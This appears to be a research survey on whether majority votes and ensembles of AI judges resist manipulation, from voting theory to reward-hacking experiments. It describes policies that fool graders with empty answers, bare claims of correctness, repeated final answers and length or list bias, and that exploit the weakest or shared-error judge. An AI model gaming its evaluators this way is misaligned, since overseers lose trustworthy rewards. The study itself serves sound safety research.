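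Later theorems address how often voters can manipulate. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) assumes that every voter's ranking is drawn uniformly at random. A randomly chosen voter then replaces their ranking with another random one. If the rule treats all three options alike, this voter gains with probability at least a constant times ε²/n, where n is the number of voters and ε is the share of possible elections in which the winner would have to change to make the rule a dictatorship.

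Finding a manipulation is not hard when there are only three options. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to four or more options, again for rules that treat all options alike. Their manipulator randomly shuffles four neighboring options in one voter's ranking and gains with probability at least ε² / (10⁹n⁴q³⁴), where q is the number of options. This bound shrinks only as a fixed power of n and q, so someone who can compute the winner can find a manipulation in polynomial time by trying random shuffles. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the condition that the rule treat all options alike, but their bound is much smaller.

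These theorems undermine hardness as a general defence, but we can learn almost nothing from them about a particular panel. For five judges and four options, the minimum success rate guaranteed by Isaksson and colleagues' formula is below 1 in 10³². The true rate can be far higher, and Mossel and Rácz say they didn't try to find the best possible bound. With four options, a judge can try all 24 rankings.

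Friedgut and colleagues give two further reasons why hardness might still have value. Real votes aren't uniformly random, and it may be that only a few voters can manipulate easily. Faliszewski and Procaccia also consider the question unsettled, although all the work they review on typical cases points towards easy manipulation. For instance, Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein found a greedy method that produces a successful plan for a coalition under the Borda count, using at most one more voter than the minimum needed.

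### Can a neural network learn to manipulate?

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested whether a learner finds manipulations in practice. They trained over 100,000 small neural networks, of 26 different sizes, to vote strategically under eight rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network knew how much its own voter liked each candidate, but had only partial information about the others' votes. For example, it might know which candidate would win each head-to-head contest, or only who would win if everyone voted honestly. They measured the average gain over honest voting, as a fraction of the difference between the voter's best and worst outcomes.

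They compared the networks with an ideal manipulator that knew every ballot and always chose the best reply. The results don't follow the complexity classification:

| Rule | Finding a winning ballot when there are many candidates | What the networks learned |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | easy | highly profitable manipulation, even by small networks |
| Minimax (the same rule as maximin) | easy | very little, among the most resistant of the eight |
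| Instant runoff | NP-hard | little in most conditions, although the ideal manipulator did well |
| Nanson (repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores) | NP-hard | profitable manipulation in two of the three ways of generating voters |

Minimax is easy to manipulate when a manipulation exists and the voter knows all the ballots, but profitable opportunities are rare and hard to recognize from partial information. The ideal manipulator gained more under instant runoff than under minimax, so instant runoff did offer profitable opportunities, but the networks missed most of them. NP-hardness can't explain this, because there are at most 720 possible ballots with six candidates. Missing information is a more likely explanation. When the networks knew who would win under honest voting, they achieved 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain.

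Holliday and colleagues worked out the best ballots in advance and trained their networks to choose them, whereas a policy in training receives only a reward for what it tries. But the policy usually faces the same judges on thousands of prompts and can gradually learn what each tends to reward, which the networks couldn't do with voters who were newly generated for each election.

Language models may also serve as voters. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., 2026) describes a test with 600 five-voter elections under five rules. The model sees all the other ballots, and different prompts tell it to vote honestly, get the best result, remember its civic duty or act as a voting expert. Each election has at most five candidates, so a program can check every possible ranking (at most 120) to find out whether the model missed a better one.

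The paper gives baselines for this test but no results from language models. In the 300 elections where a manipulation exists, a random valid ballot succeeds 22% of the time on average. The rate is 30% under instant runoff and 13% under the Borda count, the reverse of what the neural-network results might suggest. The two findings are compatible because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues selected equal numbers of manipulable elections for each rule, so these rates don't reflect how often opportunities to manipulate arise. Choosing a ballot at random also makes no use of the simple Borda strategy of ranking the strongest rival last. For elections of this size, a language model that can run code could check every possible ballot to find the best one, so computational hardness would give no protection.

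### Why the protection doesn't carry over to training

Making profitable lies hard to find favors honest voting in an election, because a voter who can't find one just reports their real preferences, which takes no computation. A policy has no such default and has to search for a response that the judges will reward, whether by improving the response or by exploiting a weakness in the panel. A rule that made winning responses hard to find would slow both kinds of search, and the policy would learn whichever kind of response was easier to find.

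Choosing which judges to satisfy is also rarely difficult. Five judges can form only 16 majorities of three or more, and training doesn't need to list them, because responses that please any majority get higher rewards. Writing a response that pleases the chosen judges is the hard part. The difficulty depends on the task and on how easily the judges can be fooled, and complexity results about the voting rule don't measure either.

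Criteria that are hard to satisfy all at once may still be easy to satisfy approximately. Suppose a rubric has 40 criteria like the conditions in Bartholdi and colleagues' logic puzzle, each met if at least one of three features is as required. Deciding whether a response can meet all 40 is NP-hard in general. But if each feature is present or absent at random, a response fails a given criterion only when all three features are wrong, which has probability 1/8. A random response meets 35 of the 40 criteria on average. If the rule averages the criteria, that response earns 87.5% of the full reward, and if the rule sets a threshold of 32, a random response will usually pass. The problem stays hard only under stricter rules, such as one that requires all 40, and an honest policy would then have to solve it too.

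Strict rules can also slow training for a reason unrelated to computational hardness. Under unanimity, choosing which judges to satisfy isn't a problem, because the policy needs all of them. But passing responses may be so rare, as in the earlier five-judge example, that the training algorithm seldom has anything to reinforce. This sparse signal holds back real improvements as well as tricks. The signal also depends on what the policy can already do. Earlier fine-tuning or easier prompts can restore it by making passing responses more common, without changing the rule or its computational complexity.

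## Does optimizing against several evaluators stop reward hacking?

In training experiments, combining several evaluators usually delays reward hacking or makes it milder, but doesn't reliably stop it. When researchers have examined what the policies learned, they have mostly found that the policies exploit errors that the evaluators share. Policies may also target some evaluators and neglect others, but few studies record each evaluator's verdicts, which are needed to detect this.

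### What a policy finds in a single judge

Judges often have weaknesses that a policy never exploits. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* studied language models that grade answers to math problems by comparing them with a reference answer. These judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematical content, such as stray symbols or a bare claim to be correct. The researchers sorted such answers into 14 patterns. To predict which one a policy would exploit first, they calculated each pattern's exposure, which is its share of the policy's responses multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate (how often the judge wrongly accepts that pattern). If a pattern makes up 4% of responses and the judge accepts it half the time, a training step with 256 responses produces about five undeserved rewards.

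The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, at first produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore added them to its fine-tuning data at several rates, chosen independently of what each judge accepted. They then trained it 33 times with GRPO, using one of seven judges as the only source of reward in each run. The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 runs, and each time it began with the pattern that had the highest exposure. Predicting from the judge's false-positive rate alone identified that pattern in only 6 of the 12 runs, and predicting from the policy's own frequencies alone identified it in only 2. Exposure also gave the correct prediction in six further runs with just two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data.

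A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge, fine-tuned for grading math, was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model it came from. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. So the weakest member of a panel is whichever judge wrongly accepts something the policy already tends to produce, and that isn't necessarily the least accurate judge.

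The calculation extends to a panel if we replace the judge's false-positive rate with the average reward that the panel gives the pattern. The judge fine-tuned for grading accepted one kind of empty answer, a single symbol, on 63% of problems, and another, an opening phrase with no work after it, on 61%. The model it came from accepted them on 13% and 37%, and a third judge accepted neither on more than 0.4%. A panel of all three would give them these shares of the full reward:

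| Rule | Single symbol | Opening phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Most vulnerable judge alone | 63% | 61% |
| Mean of the three votes | 25% | 33% |
| Majority | 8% to 13% | 23% to 37% |
| Unanimity | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |

The lower majority figures assume that the first two judges err independently, and the higher figures assume that their errors overlap as much as possible. Majority voting makes both exploits less rewarding, but it also makes the opening phrase almost three times as rewarding as the symbol, because the phrase can fool two judges.

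On hard problems, GRPO can cancel the protection that averaging gives against an exploit that fools only one judge. Suppose the reward is the mean of five judges' votes, and GRPO samples eight responses to a problem. One response fools a single judge and gets 0.2, while the other seven are wrong and get 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the exploit has an advantage of about 2.5, the same as if its reward had been 1. If one of the other seven is correct and gets 1, the exploit's advantage falls to 0.14 and the correct response gets 2.4. A policy that solves a problem one time in six will produce no correct answer in seven tries about 28% of the time. The weakest judge's influence is therefore greatest on problems the policy can't yet solve.

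The experiments with single judges are consistent with this. The researchers compared 12 pairs of runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in problem difficulty. In 7 pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. The reverse happened in none of the pairs.

Blocking a known exploit gave little protection. When the researchers repeated two runs with the first exploited pattern blocked, the policy began to exploit a different one only 10 and 20 steps later. In several other runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often later joined or replaced the first. When the judges' scores are averaged, an exploit that fools three judges could similarly replace one that fools a single judge, so a policy might begin by exploiting the weakest judge and end by exploiting an error that most of the panel shares.

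### Weak and strong judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asks whether a judge's own ability or its lead over the policy determines how badly the policy fools it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides some evidence that the lead matters. It trained a policy against a weaker judge, and Wang reports that weakening the judge further made the hacking faster.

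Wang trained two Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems. The judge was given each problem and solution but no reference answer, and the reward depended on the probability it assigned to the final answer being correct. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which began with an accuracy of 33%. Each judge "accepts" a solution if it scores it above the level that 80% of correct answers reached before training.

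| Judge (parameters) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 43% | 99% | 2% |
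| OLMo-2 (7 billion) | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to exploit, but size was a poor predictor across families. The three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up accepting from 47% to 89% of wrong answers. The wrong answers they accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic slip. In one, the only error was in the last sum.

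None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge improved accuracy by more than 4 percentage points on average. The judges were only part of the reason, because when Wang rewarded true correctness instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points but the smaller one still made no detectable gain. The smaller policy's accuracy stayed close to 33% with that reward but fell to 9% or 2% with weak judges, so the weak judges caused that drop.

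The results suggest that the judge's own ability matters more than its lead, but with only 12 combinations, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. Wang measured ability by how often a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Ability correlated at −0.69 with how deeply the policy eventually fooled the judge, while the judge's lead correlated at −0.30, which could be chance. The 0.5-billion policy also fooled the 3-billion Qwen judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5-billion policy fooled the 7-billion one, although the 3-billion judge had the larger lead.

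Suppose a developer averaged the votes of the smallest and largest Qwen judges. When each was the only judge, the smaller policy raised the small judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 54 percentage points and the large judge's by 31. It also made early progress against the small judge in about a third as many steps. A policy trained on the average would therefore probably fool the small judge first and gain more from doing so. If both judges had to approve, the large one would limit how many wrong answers could pass. Both predictions are extrapolations from the single-judge runs.

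To test whether an exploit found against one judge works on another, Wang also showed the Llama 3.2 judge the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. A score of 0 means these answers were no more convincing than the policy's original wrong answers, and 1 means the judge always accepted them. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges scored 0.07 to 0.36, although some of these were correct answers that the grading program had misread.

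The weakest judge's errors were thus largely unique to it, so a judge from another family could veto outputs that exploited them. Adding a strong judge removes these easy exploits, but the ones that remain are more likely to fool other judges too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a possible example. It reports that policies trained against judges that don't reason before grading hacked those judges severely, while policies trained against reasoning judges scored increasingly well with a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. But the latter did so partly through adversarial outputs, which suggests that the larger judge had some of the same weaknesses as the reasoning judges.

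### Ensembles of reward models

The early experiments with several evaluators used ensembles, which are groups of reward models trained to do the same job. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment. This model labeled the training data for five much smaller reward models and supplied the "true" score of the policy's responses. The five models differed only in their random seeds. Because people often disagree about which response is better, the researchers repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped.

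They compared the mean of the five scores with the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization, and with the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization. The minimum doesn't overestimate a response as long as at least one of the five models doesn't. But if one model mistakenly gives a good response a low score, the minimum will be low too.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles raised the final true score by up to about 30% compared with a single small reward model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalizing their variance did not lead to overoptimization, where the true score falls while the proxy score rises, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy.

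The researchers also used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as its output probabilities move away from the starting model's, prevented overoptimization with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large to do this, and it reduced performance considerably.

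This study also offers weak evidence that the policy may target individual reward models. As PPO raised the mean score, the variance among the five scores grew to between 2.5 and 3 times its initial value. With noisy labels and a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. The researchers suggest that a policy trained on the mean exploits whichever reward model overestimates. But the variance would also grow if the policy moved to unfamiliar responses on which the models disagreed at random. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know whether the same models gave the high scores each time, which the variance doesn't show.

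The design also cannot detect errors that the small reward models inherit from the large one, because the large model defines the true score.

*Helping or Herding?* used human preferences instead and reached a less hopeful conclusion. The researchers pretrained five language models with different random seeds, so each saw a different sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models for every task and model size. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run.

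Such scores need care to combine because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one response is than another. It can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt and fit the data equally well. If one model's scores were all 5 points too high, it would almost never give the lowest score, so the worst-case rule would in effect ignore it. To address this, the researchers trained the models to keep the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

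On familiar data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, but when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. This diversity helped in best-of-n on a summarization task, where the chosen summaries beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble that didn't. The choice of aggregation rule mattered less. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

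Reinforcement learning moved the policies further from their starting point and led to open reward hacking. Hacking was rarest with ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs, but even these ensembles did not eliminate it. A separate language model that had not seen the preference data detected more hacking than a reward model trained on that data. An evaluator trained on the same data as the panel can therefore miss some of the hacking.

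The researchers then compared policies trained on a whole ensemble with policies trained on each of its members, a fairly direct test for shared errors. Both kinds of policy developed the same habits. Summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. In the helpful assistant task, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the human data to about 50%. The ensemble didn't prevent these habits because its members rewarded them too.

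The lists may be a partial exception, because only three of the five single-member policies reached the ensemble's level of about 50%. The mean could have favored lists because three members rewarded them strongly, while the other two did so more weakly. Still, this would not show that the policy neglected those two, and the researchers attribute the lists to agreement among all five.

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaged their weights (the numbers that determine a neural network's behavior) instead of their scores. In their simplified analysis, a feature that a fraction p of the models learn to use has influence p if we average the scores, but p² if we average the weights. A feature that only one model in five learns has an influence of 0.04 instead of 0.2, while a feature that every model learns keeps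 an influence of 1. Averaging the weights should therefore suppress the quirks of individual models that a policy might target, but not the errors that all the models share.

A policy trained on a merger of six reward models beat one trained on the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. Merging more models also delayed the collapse in quality, though going from six to ten didn't raise peak quality. Ramé and colleagues expect that if every reward model relies on summary length, the merged model will too.

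Later tests of this method gave mixed results. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that it reduced the fall in a policy's win rate. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a bias still spread to every response, even as the win rate passed 90%. We would expect this failure from the p² analysis, because the reward models in that experiment preferred biased responses. A merged model also gives only one score, so nobody can check afterwards which of the original models the policy has exploited.

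### Four evaluators and a late collapse

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a more varied panel. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math problems without using the true answers. An evaluator received each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes".

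At first, the model evaluated its own solutions. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely tracking that of a model trained on the true answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, with repetitions of the final answer or claims that it had to be right.

A later experiment averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

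The use of logarithms makes targeting an unlikely explanation. Suppose three evaluators give a solution a 99% chance of being right and the fourth gives it 1%, while all four give a second solution 50%. The first solution has the higher average probability, 74.5%, but the second scores higher because its average logarithm is −0.69, against −1.16 for the first. A small increase in an evaluator's log-odds raises the score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that evaluator gives to "Yes". The policy therefore gains most from persuading the least convinced evaluator, as under unanimity, but it can gain without producing a response that all of them approve.

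A policy that neglected one of the four evaluators would thus have received a much lower reward. Rentschler and Roberts also observed that most of the evaluators accepted the formulaic solutions, which suggests a shared error. They don't report separate scores, however, so one evaluator may have rejected them. One of the four was the policy itself, so training could have changed its evaluations as well as its solutions.

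A small amount of outside information worked much better than more evaluators. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for some training problems. When 10% of problems included the answer, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run, and with 1% it fell only slightly. Afrin and Shihab showed that a developer needs this kind of evidence from outside the panel to detect an error that every judge makes.

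Rentschler and Roberts suggest that 1% is enough because the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness, but using the logarithm of the evaluator's probability as the reward may also help. Once the policy has learned to convince the evaluator, two solutions to an ordinary problem might get probabilities of 95% and 99%, so their rewards differ by only 0.04. When the evaluator is given the true answer, a wrong solution might get 1% and a right one 99%, a difference of 4.6. One such problem could then influence training about as much as 99 ordinary ones.

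If this explanation is right, the remedy depends on how the training algorithm scales rewards. GRPO normally divides them by the group's standard deviation, but Rentschler and Roberts left that step out. With it, the difference of 0.04 could count as much as the difference of 4.6, and 1% might no longer be enough.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proposes another way to use scarce but reliable verdicts. A weak verifier grades every response, and a strong one checks a random sample of those that pass. The penalty for a caught hack is large enough to offset the rewards for hacks that weren't checked. For example, if passing responses get a reward of 1 and the strong verifier checks 10% of them, a caught hack gets −9 instead. A hack then gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0 on average, the same as if the strong verifier had checked every response and given each hack 0. The method assumes that the strong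 verifier is reliable, so the policy could still exploit its errors.

### Has anyone recorded which judges a policy wins?

No experiment in preprints from 2025 and 2026 seems to both train a policy on the majority vote of distinct judges and record which judges the policy wins over. Some studies include parts of this design.

*Viva La Vida* (2026) reports each verifier's verdicts, though from a search for a mathematical proof rather than from training. Several AI verifiers checked attempts to solve an open problem. On three of twelve occasions, a Gemini model approved an attempt that a GPT model rejected, and it once called the attempt "mathematically rigorous". No other verifier approved any attempt. A system that relied on the Gemini verifier alone would have announced a solution three times. Requiring a second approval would have prevented this. The results show that one verifier can be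 much easier to convince than another, but not whether a policy would learn to exploit the difference.

The earlier experiments with majority-vote rewards don't fill this gap, because the policy cast all the votes itself, so there was no minority of independent judges to neglect. They do show that a policy can discard a correct answer to win a vote. Late in the run that collapsed, Rahman and colleagues saw the model work out the correct mass of sugar for a chemistry problem, 68.4 grams, then give 0 as its final answer to match its other samples.

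The clearest evidence of neglect comes from training with several kinds of reward. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), policies had a main task, such as writing a correct program, and an auxiliary goal, such as making it fast. Across different models, tasks and aggregation rules, the policies learned to satisfy the auxiliary goal almost every time while their correctness collapsed. This happened even when both rewards measured what they were supposed to. Methods that rebalanced the rewards failed in the same way, which the paper attributes to their treating the two goals symmetrically. As in targeting, the policies earned one part of the reward and gave up on another, but the parts were rewards for different goals rather than judges' votes on the same question.

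A direct test would log every judge's vote throughout training and check a sample of responses against known answers. If a policy were targeting a majority of five judges, three would approve increasingly often while the other two's approval rates stayed flat or fell. If it were exploiting an error that all five share, all five would approve more often while accuracy fell. The early votes would matter as much as the final ones, because a policy that ends up exploiting a shared error may have started by fooling a single judge.

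## How many independent votes does a panel of AI judges contain?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine language models from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, because they tended to make the same mistakes on the same questions. In the training experiments above, policies also learned to exploit mostly shared errors. Adding more judges of the same kind does little to correct these errors, and cleverer ways of combining the votes have helped only modestly.

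The formula given earlier for the effective number of votes comes from the variance of an average. If the errors of k judges have equal variance σ² and average correlation φ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. For n independent judges it would be σ² / n, and setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli's nine judges had an average error correlation of φ = 0.391, so they were equivalent to n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Five such judges would be equivalent to 1.95. As the number of judges k grows, n approaches 1/φ, which is 2.56 here, so no number of such judges would be equivalent to three independent ones.

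The formula describes the error of an average, so it isn't enough to calculate how often a vote goes wrong. Afrin and Shihab cite a proof by Josef Chen that pairwise correlations don't determine how often every model in a group fails at once, so a developer has to count those cases directly.

### What the jury theorem requires

The usual argument for large panels is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If voters err independently and each has the same probability, above 50%, of being right, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. For example, if nine independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time.

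Judges are independent only if learning that one got a question wrong doesn't make it more likely that another did, and keeping them apart doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each judge is right 30% of the time on the fifth of questions that contain a misleading feature, and 80% of the time on the rest. Each is right 70% of the time overall, and none sees another's vote. A majority vote of nine such judges is correct on only 80% of questions, and adding more judges doesn't help, because a larger panel is more reliably wrong on the misleading questions.

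### Nine judges on questions with known answers

Kohli tested the panel mainly on three natural language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses between two hypotheses. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. Kohli also used RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses. Each test had 1,000 items.

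| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Prediction if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The predictions come from simulated judges that have the real judges' error rates but err independently. On the three inference datasets, the real majority was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the simulated majority. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong 9% of the time.

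Mixing model families barely helped. Two judges from the same family had an average error correlation only 0.047 higher than two from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly reduced the number of effective votes, from 2.18 to 1.94. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

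Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using Dawid–Skene, a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to the independent prediction on any dataset. Choosing weights from the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. The best single judge beat all these methods on three of the four datasets, but a developer needs known answers to identify that judge.

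Replacing the older models among Kohli's judges, such as GPT-4o, with better ones wouldn't necessarily make the votes more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when their architectures and developers differed. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

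### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Some of the 51 unanimous failures may not be real failures. Of these, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which annotators disagreed most, and on 22 no label had the support of half the annotators. On average, 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer.

Afrin and Shihab describe the general problem that when a reference answer is noisy, its mistakes count as errors by every judge, so the judges look more correlated than they are. They propose comparing the panel with two references whose errors are unrelated, but such references are hard to find. When they tried two learned judges from different families as references, the two had a correlation of 0.42 with each other on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

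Doubtful labels can't explain the whole result. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed on the label, and about two on RewardBench, where the correct choices are fixed.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) offers a different explanation, that models mostly fail together because some questions are hard. Across 27,842 items, the median agreement between models was 0.498 after correcting for chance. Adjusting for each item's difficulty left a median correlation of −0.018. Kohli also adjusted for difficulty, but found that it explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5% with a finer adjustment.

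The two results are compatible because Kohli and Zinner measure difficulty differently. Kohli measures it by how much people disagree. The kind of statistical model Zinner uses estimates it from the AI models' own answers, so a question that is easy for people but misleads nearly every AI model counts as hard. Adjusting for difficulty then removes the errors a developer would worry about. Neither method makes a majority vote on such a question more accurate, but the right remedy depends on why the models err. Human judges can correct a mistake that only AI models make, while a question that is hard for everyone needs better evidence.

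### Eight AI reviewers and 1,404 papers

Newer models have similar problems with a harder task. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025, and compared the reviews with the recorded human ones. One model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors.

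These figures aren't directly comparable with Kohli's, because Kohli measures a panel in independent copies of an average judge, while Wei and colleagues measure it in human reviewers, who also make some of the same errors. Both studies still put a large panel's value at about two or three judges.

Wei and colleagues also followed the models through the later stages of peer review, when authors reply, reviewers discuss the paper and an area chair decides. The reviewers changed their scores together, and their shared errors persisted. None of six remedies, including more varied models and discouraging conformity, both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), all nine AI decision-makers contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, but on 5.8%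 when they read human ones. The difference suggests that a shared source of information can also make decision-makers err together, although the conference wasn't necessarily right in those cases.

Even with all eight reviews pooled, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Pooling worked much better in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. Planted errors are more clear-cut than many of the weaknesses that reviewers raise, which may explain some of the difference.

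Litvak's pooled total counts an error as found if any system finds it. A majority vote would miss an error that only one judge found, so a developer who wants to catch defects may do better to investigate every objection than to count votes. That would also raise more false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A policy judged by such a panel might likewise escape a penalty for leaving something out.

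### What averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab explain why additional judges eventually stop helping. They separate the panel's average error on a response from the individual judges' deviations from that average. In the simplest case, each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and a private part u, where c and the judges' private parts are all independent. With five judges, the variance of the average error is Var(c) + Var(u)/5. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the five scores around their mean, is 4/5 × Var(u).

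For example, here are two panels whose judges are equally accurate individually, each with an error variance of 4:

| Panel of five | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Independent errors | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The panel with mostly shared errors has a far less reliable average score, even though it looks better because its judges disagree much less. Adding judges could reduce the variance of its average error from 3.2 to no less than 3, while the other panel's variance would fall towards zero. A penalty for disagreement doesn't help with shared errors either, since they cause no disagreement.

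A developer can estimate Var(u) from the scores but needs outside evidence to estimate Var(c), the shared part. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) illustrates the value of such evidence with a hypothetical conference where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submissions for acceptance. Unless the reviewers err independently, their nominations are consistent with human experts accepting all 200 papers or none.

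Suppose experts then check the 200 and accept 120. This shows how many nominations were right, but not how many good papers all three reviewers missed. We can estimate that from the overlaps between reviewers. Reviewer 1 alone nominated 30 of the 120 good papers, reviewer 2 alone nominated another 30, and both nominated 6 that reviewer 3 did not. If reviewers 1 and 2 chose independently among the good papers that reviewer 3 passed over, the panel missed about 30 × 30 / 6 = 150. If their choices were positively correlated, it missed at least that many, so the 120 it found were at most 120 / 270 = 44% of the good papers.

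### How search magnifies the remaining error

In best-of-n sampling with K responses, the winner's score can't overstate its quality by more than the panel's largest error among the K. Afrin and Shihab assume that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. They prove that the expected overstatement is then at most √(2v log K), where log is the natural logarithm, plus any constant amount by which the panel overrates every response to that prompt.

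The constant doesn't affect which response wins. The winner can be worse than another response only if the panel's errors favor the winner by at least the difference in quality. The loss in quality is therefore at most the difference between the largest and smallest errors, and its expected value is at most 2√(2v log K).

The factor √(2 log K) grows slowly, from 2.6 for 32 responses to 3.7 for 1,000 and 5.3 for a million. For 32 responses, the expected overstatement is at most 4.7 points for the panel with mostly shared errors and 2.4 points for the panel with independent ones. Adding judges without limit would lower these figures to 4.6 and zero.

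This bound is less reassuring for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same limits whatever the search has already found. That condition can fail when training moves a policy toward unfamiliar responses, and Afrin and Shihab explicitly exclude such training.

### Rules that account for shared errors

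A developer can sometimes remove a shared error if it affects some judges more than others. Suppose judge 1's score is the response's quality plus two points per extra paragraph, and judge 2's score is the quality plus one point per extra paragraph. Doubling judge 2's score and subtracting judge 1's gives the quality. But if both judges add one point per extra paragraph, any weights that add up to 1 leave that point in the total.

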